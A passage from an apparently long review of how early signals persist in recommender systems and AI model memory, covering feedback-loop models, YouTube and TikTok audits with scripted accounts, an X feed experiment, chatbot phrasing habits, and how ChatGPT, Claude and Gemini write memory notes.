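The paradox in the title is an old finding that recommenders seem to broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what everyone consumes together. Barlacchi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the final month across values of η. Music listeners who followed more recommendations spread their listening much more evenly over artists. Among shoppers, the effect on individuals was mild, but total sales became more concentrated. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for almost all sales. Under one recommender, it rose from 0.71 when no purchases were recommended to 0.95 when all of them were.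 As the share of recommended purchases went from 20% to 80% under that recommender, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%.

Within each simulation, though, individual consumption became less even from month to month at every value of η. People who followed more recommendations started with more even consumption, but evenness declined in much the same way for everyone. A designer who checked only the final month would have concluded that recommendations broaden people's habits, and would have missed that those habits were narrowing over time.

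Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the feedback loop, which is hard to accept as it stands because the decline also appears at η = 0, where nobody follows recommendations. Part of the decline probably comes from the user model, in which people keep returning to their past favourites. Part may also come from the measure, because the Gini coefficient can rise as purchases accumulate even if habits don't change. If a customer buys coffee 80% of the time and tea 20%, her first two purchases may be one of each, which gives a coefficient of 0. After 100 purchases, the same habit gives about 0.3.

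The individual measure has another weakness for studying lock-in. It covers only the items a person has consumed, so a customer who repeatedly buys only one dinosaur book also scores 0 and looks perfectly varied. A tester should also count the different topics. The study also dropped people who were active for less than three months of any year, partly to avoid cold-start problems, so its results provide little evidence about newcomers.

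### Why the measures disagree

Individual variety, similarity between users and concentration on popular items can change independently. For example, three customers might each buy two books, the first choosing only crime, the second only dinosaurs and the third only cookery. If the shop persuades each of them to swap one book for the same memoir, each customer's purchases become more varied, but every pair of customers now has a title in common and the memoir makes up half of all sales. If the shop instead persuades them to swap one book for gardening, travel and poetry respectively, variety rises just as much, but the customers have no titles in common and no book outsells the others.

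In the simulations, the Amazon recommenders that concentrated sales most also made customers more alike, more than doubling the average Jaccard index in some cases. On Last.fm, one recommender made individual listening more even without bringing the top artists any new listeners. People only divided their time differently among the artists they already played. Chaney and colleagues found two recommenders that made users about equally similar, though one concentrated consumption much more than the other.

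None of these measures replaces the clone test. All three could stay flat while one customer in ten gets the wrong books because of a gift, if the errors go in different directions and cancel out.

### When tastes change as well

So far the simulated customer's tastes have stayed fixed. But if seeing dinosaur books makes her like them, the system can create the preference it wrongly inferred. Several models describe how this might happen, and they differ in how much the first few interactions matter.

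*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in each item as a number μ, which can be positive or negative. She clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance. In the basic version, μ rises by a small step δ each time she clicks and falls by δ each time she ignores the item. Once μ is above zero, she is more likely to click than not, so it tends to rise further, and once it is below zero, it tends to fall further.

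They called an interest weakly degenerate if it eventually moves further from its starting point than any given limit, and strongly degenerate if it also stays away. The proof of weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance of moving up when interest is high and some chance of moving down when it is low. This can hold even if clicks reduce interest, as they might when someone has had enough of a topic. Interest would then keep returning to zero, but rare long runs would still eventually carry it past any limit. Strong degeneracy is more worrying, but it also requires steps of limited size and an average push outwards that does not fade at the extremes.

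In both cases, the system must keep showing the item forever. The choice of recommender then mainly determines how fast tastes become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 100 items, showing five at each of 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Tastes became extreme fastest under a recommender that always chose the items with the fastest-growing interest, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly. Thompson sampling and UCB were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. Adding a little random noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up the process, because the noise led it to show items whose appeal grew faster. The best remedies were continued exploration and a catalogue that grew at least in proportion to time, so that no single item had to appear repeatedly.

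The clone test gives a more reassuring result in this model than the word "degenerate" suggests, because early accidents decide the outcome only for topics a customer has almost no feelings about. When a shop keeps showing dinosaur books to a customer whose interest in them starts at exactly 0, and the step is 0.01, she has about a 54% chance of ending up loving them if she clicks on the first one and a 46% chance if she ignores it. Five early clicks raise the chance to 69%, and five early misses lower it to 31%. But a customer who starts with an interest of 0.3, and so clicks 57% of the time, has a 99.9% chance of ending up loving them, and even ten misses in a row at the start lower that only to about 98%. Her click rate also rises slowly, taking more than 400 showings on average to go from 57% to 90%.

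#### Which kinds of noise help

Real interests fluctuate from day to day. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) extended the model to test whether these fluctuations break the loop. In their first version, the user's mood adds a random amount to her interest at each step, equally likely to be positive or negative. The loop persists however large the fluctuations are. A user with a positive underlying interest still clicks more often than not, so her interest still grows on average, though more slowly.

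In their second version, the user sometimes loses all interest and starts over, which does limit the loop. If a complete reset happens with probability q at each step, her expected interest stays below the average step size times (1/q − 1). With their average step of 0.005 and a reset every 100 steps, the limit is about 0.5, where she clicks 62% of the time. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5, where she clicks more than 99% of the time. Partial resets also limit her interest, but less effectively.

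The proofs assume that the system has settled on a fixed set of items. In simulations with four recommendation policies, the limit held even when this was not strictly true. However, a reset in the user's interests does not reset her profile, which may still contain a year of clicks on dinosaurs after her enthusiasm for them vanishes overnight. Khritankov and Pilkevich did not test policies that discount old data.

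#### A user who can end up on either side

The opinion model in Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, comes closest to a clone test. A reader has an opinion on some issue between −1 and +1, and a news site shows her one article at a time, each either for (+1) or against (−1). After each article, her new opinion is

α × (initial opinion) + β × (current opinion) + γ × (article's position),

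where the three weights add up to 1. She clicks on an article in favour with probability (1 + opinion)/2 and on one against with probability (1 − opinion)/2. The site shows one of each, then shows whichever side has the higher click rate 95% of the time and the other side 5% of the time.

In one set of simulations, the reader began mildly in favour, at 0.30, with α = 0.15, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.15. Some runs settled into showing mostly articles in favour, and others mostly articles against. Rossi and colleagues derived formulas for the average opinion in each case, which give +0.60 and −0.30 respectively with these numbers. The same reader can therefore become twice as convinced or change sides, depending on chance. An average over all the runs would describe neither group, so they analysed the two separately. Early clicks fairly often favour the side the reader initially disagrees with, which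 has the higher click rate after the first two articles about 13% of the time.

Some runs that began on one side did move to the other, but once a run has settled, exploration does little to shift the reader. When the site tries articles in favour, the reader at −0.30 clicks on only 35% of them, compared with 65% of articles against, so the test confirms the profile. By then the profile is accurate, but it describes a preference that the site helped to create.

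Her opinion is easy to change back, since two articles in favour in a row would move it from −0.30 to about +0.18. But the site shows two in a row by chance only once in 400 tries, and it scores each side by its click rate over the whole history, which two clicks barely alter. The lock-in occurs because her opinion depends mostly on recent articles, while the site's scores change slowly. A site that gave more weight to recent clicks, or tried the other side for several articles in a row, would probably escape the lock-in more often.

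The site would have a reason to try, because it gets clicks on 77% of its articles at +0.60 and on only about 64% at −0.30. More randomness also reduces the effect on her opinion, but lowers the click rate. If the site shows the less successful side 25% of the time, the two outcomes become +0.40 and −0.10, and the click rate in the better case falls to 60%.

A strong initial opinion rules out one of the two outcomes. Both are possible only if the initial opinion is no further from zero than (γ/α)(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of articles from the less successful side. With the weights above, that limit is 0.9, so both outcomes are possible for almost anyone. With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, it is 0.45. As in Jiang and colleagues' model, chance matters most for people without firm preferences, but this modest change in the weights halves the range of initial opinions for which chance can decide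 the outcome.

#### Preference amplification

Jiang and colleagues treated items as unrelated to each other. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies the more realistic case in which a click on one video changes the scores of similar videos. The system multiplies the user's list of numbers by the item's to get a score s, and predicts a click with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The user's true probability of liking an item is always further from 50% than the prediction. For a moderately sensitive user, when the system predicts 62%, the true probability is 79%. The system learns from the user's clicks and raises its prediction to 79%, but by then the true probability has risen to 85%.

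They proved that this feedback loop has only one equilibrium, where the system predicts no preference for or against anything, and that any departure from it grows. In simulations, both with 100,000 artificial items and with users and items taken from film and song ratings, recommendations narrowed towards whatever the system had first predicted the user would like. When a user leaned towards a type of content that made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, her chance of seeing it still rose steadily, as recommendations moved towards it through similar but more common items. Updating the profile more slowly weakened the effect.

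This model assumes that early accidents shape a user's tastes, so it can't test whether they do. The user's true preference depends only on the system's current score and her sensitivity, so she has no tastes of her own to return to. If the bookshop wrongly gives dinosaur books a positive score, she immediately likes them. Cloned users with opposite first profiles would always end up with opposite tastes.

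Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users who were shown an average of over 25% borderline nudity among their videos in a week, and multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of them. A control group of the same size kept the ordinary rankings. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

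This is good evidence that the system had been showing these people more of the content than suited them, but not that their tastes had shifted. If repeated exposure had made them want more of it, removing it should have reduced their activity, at least at first. The rise fits better with a system that had overestimated a passing interest, or with people who had grown tired of the videos. The experiment also didn't test the slower updates that worked in simulation, because changing the parameters of a production system was not feasible.

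### How the assumed psychology decides the answer

The models differ most in what the user forgets. Suppose two copies of a reader see different things in the first week and then have identical experiences, including every click. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the difference in their interests never changes. In Rossi and colleagues' model, each later article multiplies the difference in their opinions by 0.7, leaving less than 3% of it after ten articles. In the model with resets, a single complete reset removes it. A designer could get almost any curve for D(n) by choosing among these models, without changing the recommender.

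Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that such choices should be based on experiments with people, and they review three effects that shift preferences in different directions.

The first is mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. In one experiment with pictures of invented products, each additional viewing raised ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03. Through this effect, a customer would come to like what the bookshop had wrongly assumed they liked early on.

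Hedonic adaptation works against the feedback loop because people's enjoyment drifts back towards a personal baseline, and repetition can reduce it quickly. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in, and ratings of paintings fell by about 12 points over three short viewings. A customer who adapted this way would tire of dinosaur books and return to crime fiction, if the shop still offered any.

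In operant conditioning, the effect of an experience depends on what the person expected. Someone who expected little from a dinosaur book and enjoyed it becomes keener on the topic, while someone who expected a lot and found it ordinary loses interest. The same early recommendation could therefore give one customer a lasting interest in a topic and end another's. Curmei and colleagues note that the link to recommenders is weakest for operant conditioning, since most of the evidence concerns behaviour and much of it comes from animals.

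The experiments on adaptation lasted seconds or days, so these figures cannot be used directly in a two-year simulation. They do show that modeling reinforcement alone is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one. Curmei and colleagues point out that the models of Jiang, Rossi and Kalimeris and their colleagues all predict extreme preferences, while audits of real platforms generally do not find effects that strong. They suggest rejecting any model in which users end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. That seems a sensible first filter for models of average users, though a few real people may well behave that way.

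### Checking simulated users against real ones

A language model can now simulate the user, so developers don't need to write a formula for the user's behaviour. This is the only practical option for testing an assistant, because the simulated user has to write messages, as those of Kaneko and colleagues did.

However, a language model that writes realistic sentences may not make realistic choices. The model in Arcanjo and colleagues' travel study was far too confident, and its repeated answers were too alike. A hundred customers played by one model could likewise behave more like a few customers copied many times. The simulation would then include too few people with unusual tastes, whom an early mistake is most likely to hurt.

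The simulated user's instructions can also make recovery look too easy. A model told that it is a crime reader who once bought a gift may mention crime fiction at the first opportunity, and the assistant would then correct the user's profile within a session. Many real customers never explain a purchase. The designer should control how often simulated users volunteer such facts, using rates from real conversations where they exist, and check how D(n) changes when they stay silent.

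A simulation must match everyday statistics, such as click rates by position or the share of purchases that start with a search, but this is not enough, because many different user models can reproduce the same averages and still predict different effects from a change. Jiang and colleagues had this problem when they compared their theory with film ratings, where the result depended on which stand-in they used for the user's interest. A harder test is to replay an experiment the company has already run. If it once doubled the rate of exploration for half its users, the simulated users should respond to the same change about as much as the real ones did.

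Laboratory results can serve the same purpose. In Vanlooy and colleagues' experiment with bags of balls, people's false first impressions mostly faded when losses were common but not when losses were rare. A simulated user who recovers equally well in both conditions is too good at correcting mistakes. For assistants, Zhu and colleagues' chatbot logs can help check how quickly simulated users settle into habits of phrasing.

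Even an imperfect simulation can find faults before launch. If one gift purchase permanently skews a recommender's suggestions when simulated customers have steady tastes and often search for products on their own, the recommender is unlikely to do better with real customers. Passing such an easy test is weaker evidence about how it will perform after launch. A comparison between two recommenders deserves some trust if the same one performs better under every plausible user model, including models of users who tire of repetition and users who come to like whatever they see.

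How long an early mistake takes to fade is much harder to simulate, because it depends heavily on numbers the designer has to supply. In the bookshop, the most important number is the share of purchases that follow a recommendation. The shop can estimate this from its logs if it records how each customer reached each book, though some customers who clicked on a recommendation would have found the book anyway. If the plausible range is 50% to 80%, the gap after 100 purchases could be from 11 to 43 points, and simulating more customers won't narrow that range.

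## Measuring how long early signals last on live systems

Testers can measure how long an early signal lasts on a live system instead of assuming a duration. Scripted accounts isolate the system's effect because the preferences they simulate stay fixed. Studies of people also capture changes in users' habits and opinions, but the causes of those changes are harder to identify.

Most of the scripted tests below concern YouTube and TikTok, and the test accounts start by watching at least 25 videos on one topic. None measures the effect of a single gift purchase or mistaken click, which should usually fade sooner.

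### Building matched accounts

A counterfactual comparison on a live system needs at least three accounts, two with the same opening interactions and one with different ones. The matching pair shows how much accounts diverge by chance.

Chance alone can produce large differences between accounts' recommendations. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) found that accounts with identical settings shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. A tester who waited for two accounts' recommendations to match completely would therefore report lock-in even where there was none.

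The accounts should have the same location and sign-up details and run at the same time, because the supply of videos changes from day to day. Researchers can also copy an account's history. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that TikTok's app sent while one account watched videos. They altered the data to look as if it came from a new account, then sent it to TikTok again.

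To check the copies, they requested the next 200 videos in each feed without reporting any watches or skips. Scrolling through the feeds would have spoiled the check, because skipping a video is itself a signal. Four copies got about as many cooking videos as the original, and many more than three fresh accounts did.

A tester should also confirm that the platform registers the script's actions. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) reran earlier audits and requested their accounts' records under European data-protection law. They found signs in these records that TikTok's recommender ignored likes and follows in some of the tests. If two accounts differ only in early follows that never registered, their feeds will look alike from the first day, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the signal faded.

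Small samples can hide a lasting difference too. Suppose a fresh account gets 17 cooking videos out of 200 and an account with an old interest in cooking gets 34. That is twice as many, but the difference just misses significance at the 99% level that Kaplan and colleagues use. It is better to decide in advance how large a remaining difference would matter, then run enough accounts to detect it.

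### How quickly YouTube's recommendations change

The most careful measurement of how long early signals last comes from Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Their scripted accounts replayed the viewing histories of real people from a large American panel. To measure duration, they chose 44 histories with a lot of far-right news. One account watched 30 videos from such a history and another watched 120. Both then switched to the history of a randomly chosen user who watched moderate news.

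Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored the political slant of the recommendations after every video. After about 30 videos, the average slant of the sidebar, which lists suggestions beside the current video, matched what moderate users see. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

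The longer far-right history affected how quickly the homepage changed, but not how quickly the sidebar did. Accounts with that history still had more partisan homepage recommendations 90 videos after the switch.

The figure of 30 videos therefore applies best to the sidebar, where a user's history probably matters least because recommendations depend heavily on the current video. The homepage is a better test of the profile. Even there, YouTube seems to give recent viewing more weight than a plain average would. In a plain average, 30 old videos would still have a quarter of the weight after 90 new ones.

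These accounts also watched a fixed list of videos, so we can't tell from them whether someone who relies on the homepage would find the videos they need to watch to correct its recommendations.

Another experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues comes closer to that case. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One then watched that person's next 60 videos. The other three watched only recommended videos, with one taking the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video. Across 125 histories, the accounts that followed recommendations generally watched less partisan videos than the one that copied the person. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news.

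The feedback loop therefore didn't push these accounts towards more extreme videos. Short bursts of far-right viewing just before the split didn't either, which is mildly reassuring about accidental signals. But an account can become more moderate than the person it copied and still show traces of the old history. The experiment could have detected those traces only if it had included accounts that watched moderate videos first and then followed recommendations.

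The timing may also differ for real users. The scripts fit several months of viewing into two or three days in early 2023. If YouTube discounts a video by how long ago it was watched, as well as by how many videos have been watched since, an early interest would fade after fewer videos for someone who watches one a day.

#### Leaving a misinformation bubble

Tomlein and colleagues tested whether accounts could get out of a filter bubble of misinformation. In March 2021, they ran ten accounts on each of five conspiracy topics. Each account watched 40 videos promoting the theory, then 40 debunking it.

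For theories about the September 11 attacks, videos promoting the theory rose from 14% to 43% of the recommendations, then fell back to 13%. For vaccines, such videos rose from 2% to 13%, and the recommendations improved significantly after the debunking videos. On the other three topics, the first 40 videos produced no significant worsening. On two of these, the recommendations ended up better than they began. Videos debunking the flat Earth theory, for example, rose from 19% to 48% of the recommendations.

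So 40 videos were enough to reverse most of the effect where a bubble had formed. Fewer might have been enough, because Tomlein and colleagues coded the recommendations only at the start and end of each phase. They also coded only the suggestions beside videos and not the homepage, where the influence of old viewing lasted longer in the later study.

The design has no accounts that watched only debunking videos, so a return to 13% doesn't prove that the first phase had stopped mattering. Accounts that had never watched the conspiracy videos might have been at 5% by then.

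The mix of search results for these topics changed little in either phase, which supports the idea that search can supply evidence the recommendations leave out.

### TikTok and the missing comparison

TikTok builds a profile quickly. Kaplan and colleagues used accounts that each searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The cooking and sports betting accounts each got 89 videos on their topic, and the fitness account got 76. An account that skipped everything got 17 videos on cooking and 3 each on fitness and sports betting.

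In a further test with copied cooking accounts, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them and 16% for accounts that skipped them. The 16% is an average over all 200 videos, so the share was probably lower by the end. Marking cooking videos "Not Interested" cut the average to 4.75%.

After skipping a topic for 200 videos, some accounts began watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept skipping. Relapses occurred in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs.

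The test mainly shows that TikTok responds to renewed viewing. Any account that starts watching cooking videos should get more of them, so the increase doesn't show that the old profile came back. The experiment needed a fresh account that started watching cooking videos at the same time. If the account with the old interest had then got more of them than the fresh one, that would have shown that its history still mattered.

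#### The same opening on different topics

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) had 32 accounts each watch 25 videos on one contested topic in September 2025. After a day's break, the accounts used the main feed for up to an hour a day for 15 days. They watched, liked and bookmarked every cooking video and every video that matched their topic and point of view.

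| Opening topic | Videos on that topic over 15 days, eight accounts together |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat Earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking eventually took over the feed for the first three topics, although none of these accounts had opened with it. In the politics accounts, political videos quickly reached 60–80% of the feed and mostly stayed there, with cooking at about a quarter. These accounts kept liking political videos, so the opening alone doesn't explain why politics lasted.

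The climate accounts show the opposite problem from a gift purchase. Their early signals were accurate, and they would have liked any matching climate video, but TikTok showed them almost none. A system that drops early interests quickly can lose real ones as well as accidental ones. Cooking is more popular than these topics, which may partly explain the result, but popularity can't be the only reason because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were about equally popular.

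#### A lasting difference between openings

Pecher and colleagues' results also include something close to a counterfactual comparison, though they don't present it as one. Another 32 accounts started with 25 cooking videos, followed by 25 on a contested topic. After that, these accounts followed the same rules as the first group, liking both cooking and their contested topic.

For US politics, accounts that started with politics alone got mostly politics, while accounts that also started with cooking got mostly cooking and only a little politics, even after watching another 25 political videos on the third day. The difference was still there after 15 days.

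This is the clearest sign of lasting path dependence in these audits, and it appeared in accounts that chose from what the feed offered. These accounts liked both topics, much like the customer in the urn example who clicks on everything, so neither feed was wrong for them and the result isn't lock-in.

Each group had only eight political accounts, and if the groups ran on different days, the news may explain part of the difference. The result also doesn't show that the order of the topics matters, because every account in the second group watched cooking first. Reversing the order for half of them would have tested that.

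A feed can also lean one way even when an account's first interactions were balanced. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four accounts that watched equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning political videos at the start, then watched both kinds whenever they appeared. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the accounts' feeds started at about −0.7 and ended at about −0.8. A tester who ran only a left-leaning account might have attributed that slant to the first videos the account watched.

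Designers can't treat any of these figures as constants. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the TikTok audits in early 2025, over three years after the oldest of them, watching a video had the strongest influence on the feed, whereas following an account had mattered most in the original work. Choosing a slightly different topic or a different measure could also change the conclusion. A company that wants to know how long early signals last on its own service should therefore repeat the test after major changes to the recommender.

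### Effects that remain after the algorithm is off

Scripted accounts can't show whether early recommendations change people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by randomly assigning active American users of the social network X to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

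About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with those who stayed. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards the other party didn't measurably change.

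The other participants had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default. Switching it off had almost no effect on their views. The estimate was 0.017 standard deviations, and its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A complete reversal would have been −0.12, which is outside that interval, so the result is evidence against one.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, and posts from news organizations were 58% less common. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

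Those follows would continue to affect a user's feed after the algorithm was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the other group's. In a shop, a newsletter subscription could have the same effect. If a customer subscribes to dinosaur news because of an early recommendation, correcting her profile won't cancel the subscription.

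However, no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two effects come from different groups of people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A direct test would be to switch the algorithm on for several weeks, switch it off for a random half of the users, and survey everyone again later.

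The participants were also established users. Because the algorithmic feed is the default, many of those on the chronological feed had probably seen the algorithmic one before, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a newcomer's first sessions.

Gauthier and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram that also found no effect on political attitudes when researchers switched the algorithm off. Early exposure may have had a lasting influence there too, or the algorithm may never have influenced those attitudes. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who haven't used it.

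#### Learning less about one's own tastes

A user can also fail to correct a profile because she never learns what she likes. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo model someone who is unsure how much she cares about different features of a film and learns a little from each film she watches. They compare a user who chooses for herself with one who always follows a personalized recommender.

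In simulations based on real film ratings, a user who followed recommendations got better films than one who chose independently, but learned less about her own tastes. She then made worse choices whenever she had to choose without the recommender. When the recommender was randomly unavailable a small proportion of the time, she learned almost as much as the independent user, and her films were only slightly worse.

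The ratings came from people, but Rafieian and Zuo assumed how users learn, so the result is evidence of a plausible risk rather than a measured effect. The result matters for the bookshop because the customer's own choices closed the gap between the simulated twins. If she never discovers that she enjoys crime fiction, she has no reason to search for it. Her preferences stay the same, unlike those in the mathematical models of changing tastes, but she learns less about them.

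### Early habits with chatbots

Chatbot users can settle into early habits even if the system keeps no memory of them. To study this, Zhu and colleagues split each opening message in their chatbot logs into the task, such as writing a Python program, and the phrasing around it, such as "please". They then used a language model to convert each part into a list of numbers to measure how much two messages differed.

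According to curves fitted by Zhu and colleagues, a long-term user had tried about 2.2 types of phrasing after five sessions and 3.5 after twenty, compared with about 14 types of task after twenty. Users' phrasing probably settles, since it became more alike in neighbouring sessions over time, and this pattern almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each user's sessions.

Users continued to differ in their phrasing. The average distance between two users stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between neighbouring sessions of the same user. People also adapted their phrasing to the task, especially when they wanted emotional support.

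These results show that users settle early, but they don't establish path dependence, because a user might try several styles and then settle on the one she would have preferred regardless of her early interactions.

#### Does early use cause later use?

The stronger evidence for path dependence is the reuse of early words, which Zhu and colleagues measured in 1,911 long-term users. The 318 who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, while the others used it in 2.5%, a ratio of 11.5. Of the thirteen words and phrases studied, "I" had the lowest ratio and "hi" the highest.

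Ratios like these can arise even if early use has no effect on later use. Suppose 13% of users write "please" in 35% of their sessions, and everyone else writes it in 1.5%. Nobody's habits change, and each session is independent of the others. About 18% of all users would then write "please" at least once in their first five sessions. Those users would write it in 23% of later sessions, compared with 2.1% for the rest, which is a ratio of 11.

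This is a selection effect, in which early use identifies the people who already had the habit. Selection can also explain why the ratios for the letter b and the comma are much lower, because people probably differ less in how often they use those than in how often they say "please".

Zhu and colleagues tried to account for selection with a mixed-effects regression. For user u in session k, the model is

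log-odds of using the word = β₀ + β₁ × Primeᵤ + β₂ × k + bᵤ,

where Primeᵤ is 1 if the user wrote the word in the first five sessions and 0 otherwise. The random intercept bᵤ represents the user's general tendency to use the word. The estimate of β₁ was positive and statistically significant for all thirteen words and phrases.

The adjustment doesn't solve the problem, because a model of this kind normally assumes that bᵤ is unrelated to Primeᵤ. People with a strong tendency to write "please" are much more likely to write it in their first five sessions, so bᵤ and Primeᵤ are closely related. Primeᵤ also has only one value per user, so the model can estimate its effect only by comparing people. In the invented population above, the model would estimate a large effect of early use where there is none.

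The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. The odds ratio for "please" is about 16 in the raw figures and 79 after adjustment. If the adjustment had removed the effect of existing habits, the association should have shrunk. Random-intercept models often give larger odds ratios because they compare users with the same underlying tendency, so the increase doesn't mean that early use has a stronger effect than the raw figures suggest.

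Users whose first five messages were more varied kept using the chatbot for longer, with each extra 0.1 in average distance predicting about 77% more days of use. Selection could also explain this result, since someone with many uses for a chatbot has reasons both to vary her messages and to come back.

To test whether early experience has a lasting effect, developers could randomly assign a chatbot's new users to two groups. One group would see example requests written in polite sentences and the other would see short commands, and the examples would disappear after five sessions. If the groups still wrote differently at session twenty, the early examples would be the likely cause.

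The logs cover one event that resembles an experiment, when a service that had offered only GPT-3.5 added GPT-4. Users who tried both began to vary their phrasing again, which suggests that their habits were not fixed. But these users chose to switch, perhaps because they wanted to experiment or had a new kind of task, and the study didn't compare them with similar users who stayed on GPT-3.5.

The records run from April 2023 to May 2024 and identify users by IP address, so people sharing an office connection may be counted as one person. Many of these people had probably used a chatbot elsewhere before their first recorded session. Users of current assistants also start with more experience, and many current assistants carry memories from one conversation to the next, so the figure of about five sessions may no longer hold.

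## Deciding what an assistant should store from early conversations

The chatbot users in Zhu and colleagues' logs carried their own early habits from session to session. An assistant with memory also carries over its notes about the user. A shop can reinterpret a purchase record later because the record shows only that a purchase happened. An assistant often records a conclusion instead, such as "likes jasmine tea", and later conversations start from it. How long an accidental signal lasts then depends partly on when the assistant writes its notes and how much it assumes.

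### When assistants write their notes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first memory feature in April 2024. It wrote short notes, called saved memories, during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that these notes tended to become outdated, so in April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on many past chats. A new version, which began to roll out in June 2026, keeps a running summary and revises it as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore becomes a note that she went there. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the summary shown to users may leave out details the assistant can still use. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories.

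Anthropic's assistant, Claude, moved in the opposite direction. Its older memory, which a small number of organizations still have, combined a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude now writes to memory during the chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude takes this into account in the next conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the new memory as a set of topics that users can read, edit or delete.

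Google's Gemini uses both saved facts and information it looks up. Users can save facts by typing them into a settings page or asking Gemini to remember them, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini can also consult past chats, a setting that Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says is on by default. Google says the system determines whether any of this material is relevant to each prompt. If users grant access, this material can also include details from Gmail, Photos and Search history, according to Google's *Make the switch*.

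The timing of a memory write affects whether an assistant mistakes an incidental request for a preference. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to order jasmine tea and, six messages later, asks for help with a birthday card for her sister. An assistant that writes during the first exchange may store "likes jasmine tea" before the card comes up. One that writes after the session can consider both requests together. A running summary can also include a remark from the following month, such as "my sister loved the tea". But if the system writes each summary from the previous one, an early mistake can persist after the evidence behind it is gone. Rebuilding the summary from the original chats gives the system another chance to read the purchase correctly.

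OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and stays current, and reports gains on all three. None of these tests measures how many of ChatGPT's notes were never true.

### Who decides what goes in

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember, but in practice users ask for very few of them.

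*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations. The records of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found a request in 84 cases (4.1%), and ChatGPT wrote the rest without one.

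Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found that users asked for nearly the same share of memory updates, 4.64%, in a larger and very different sample of 7,051 updates from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They counted these requests by searching for similar phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings by accepting anything at least 80% similar to a phrase on their list.

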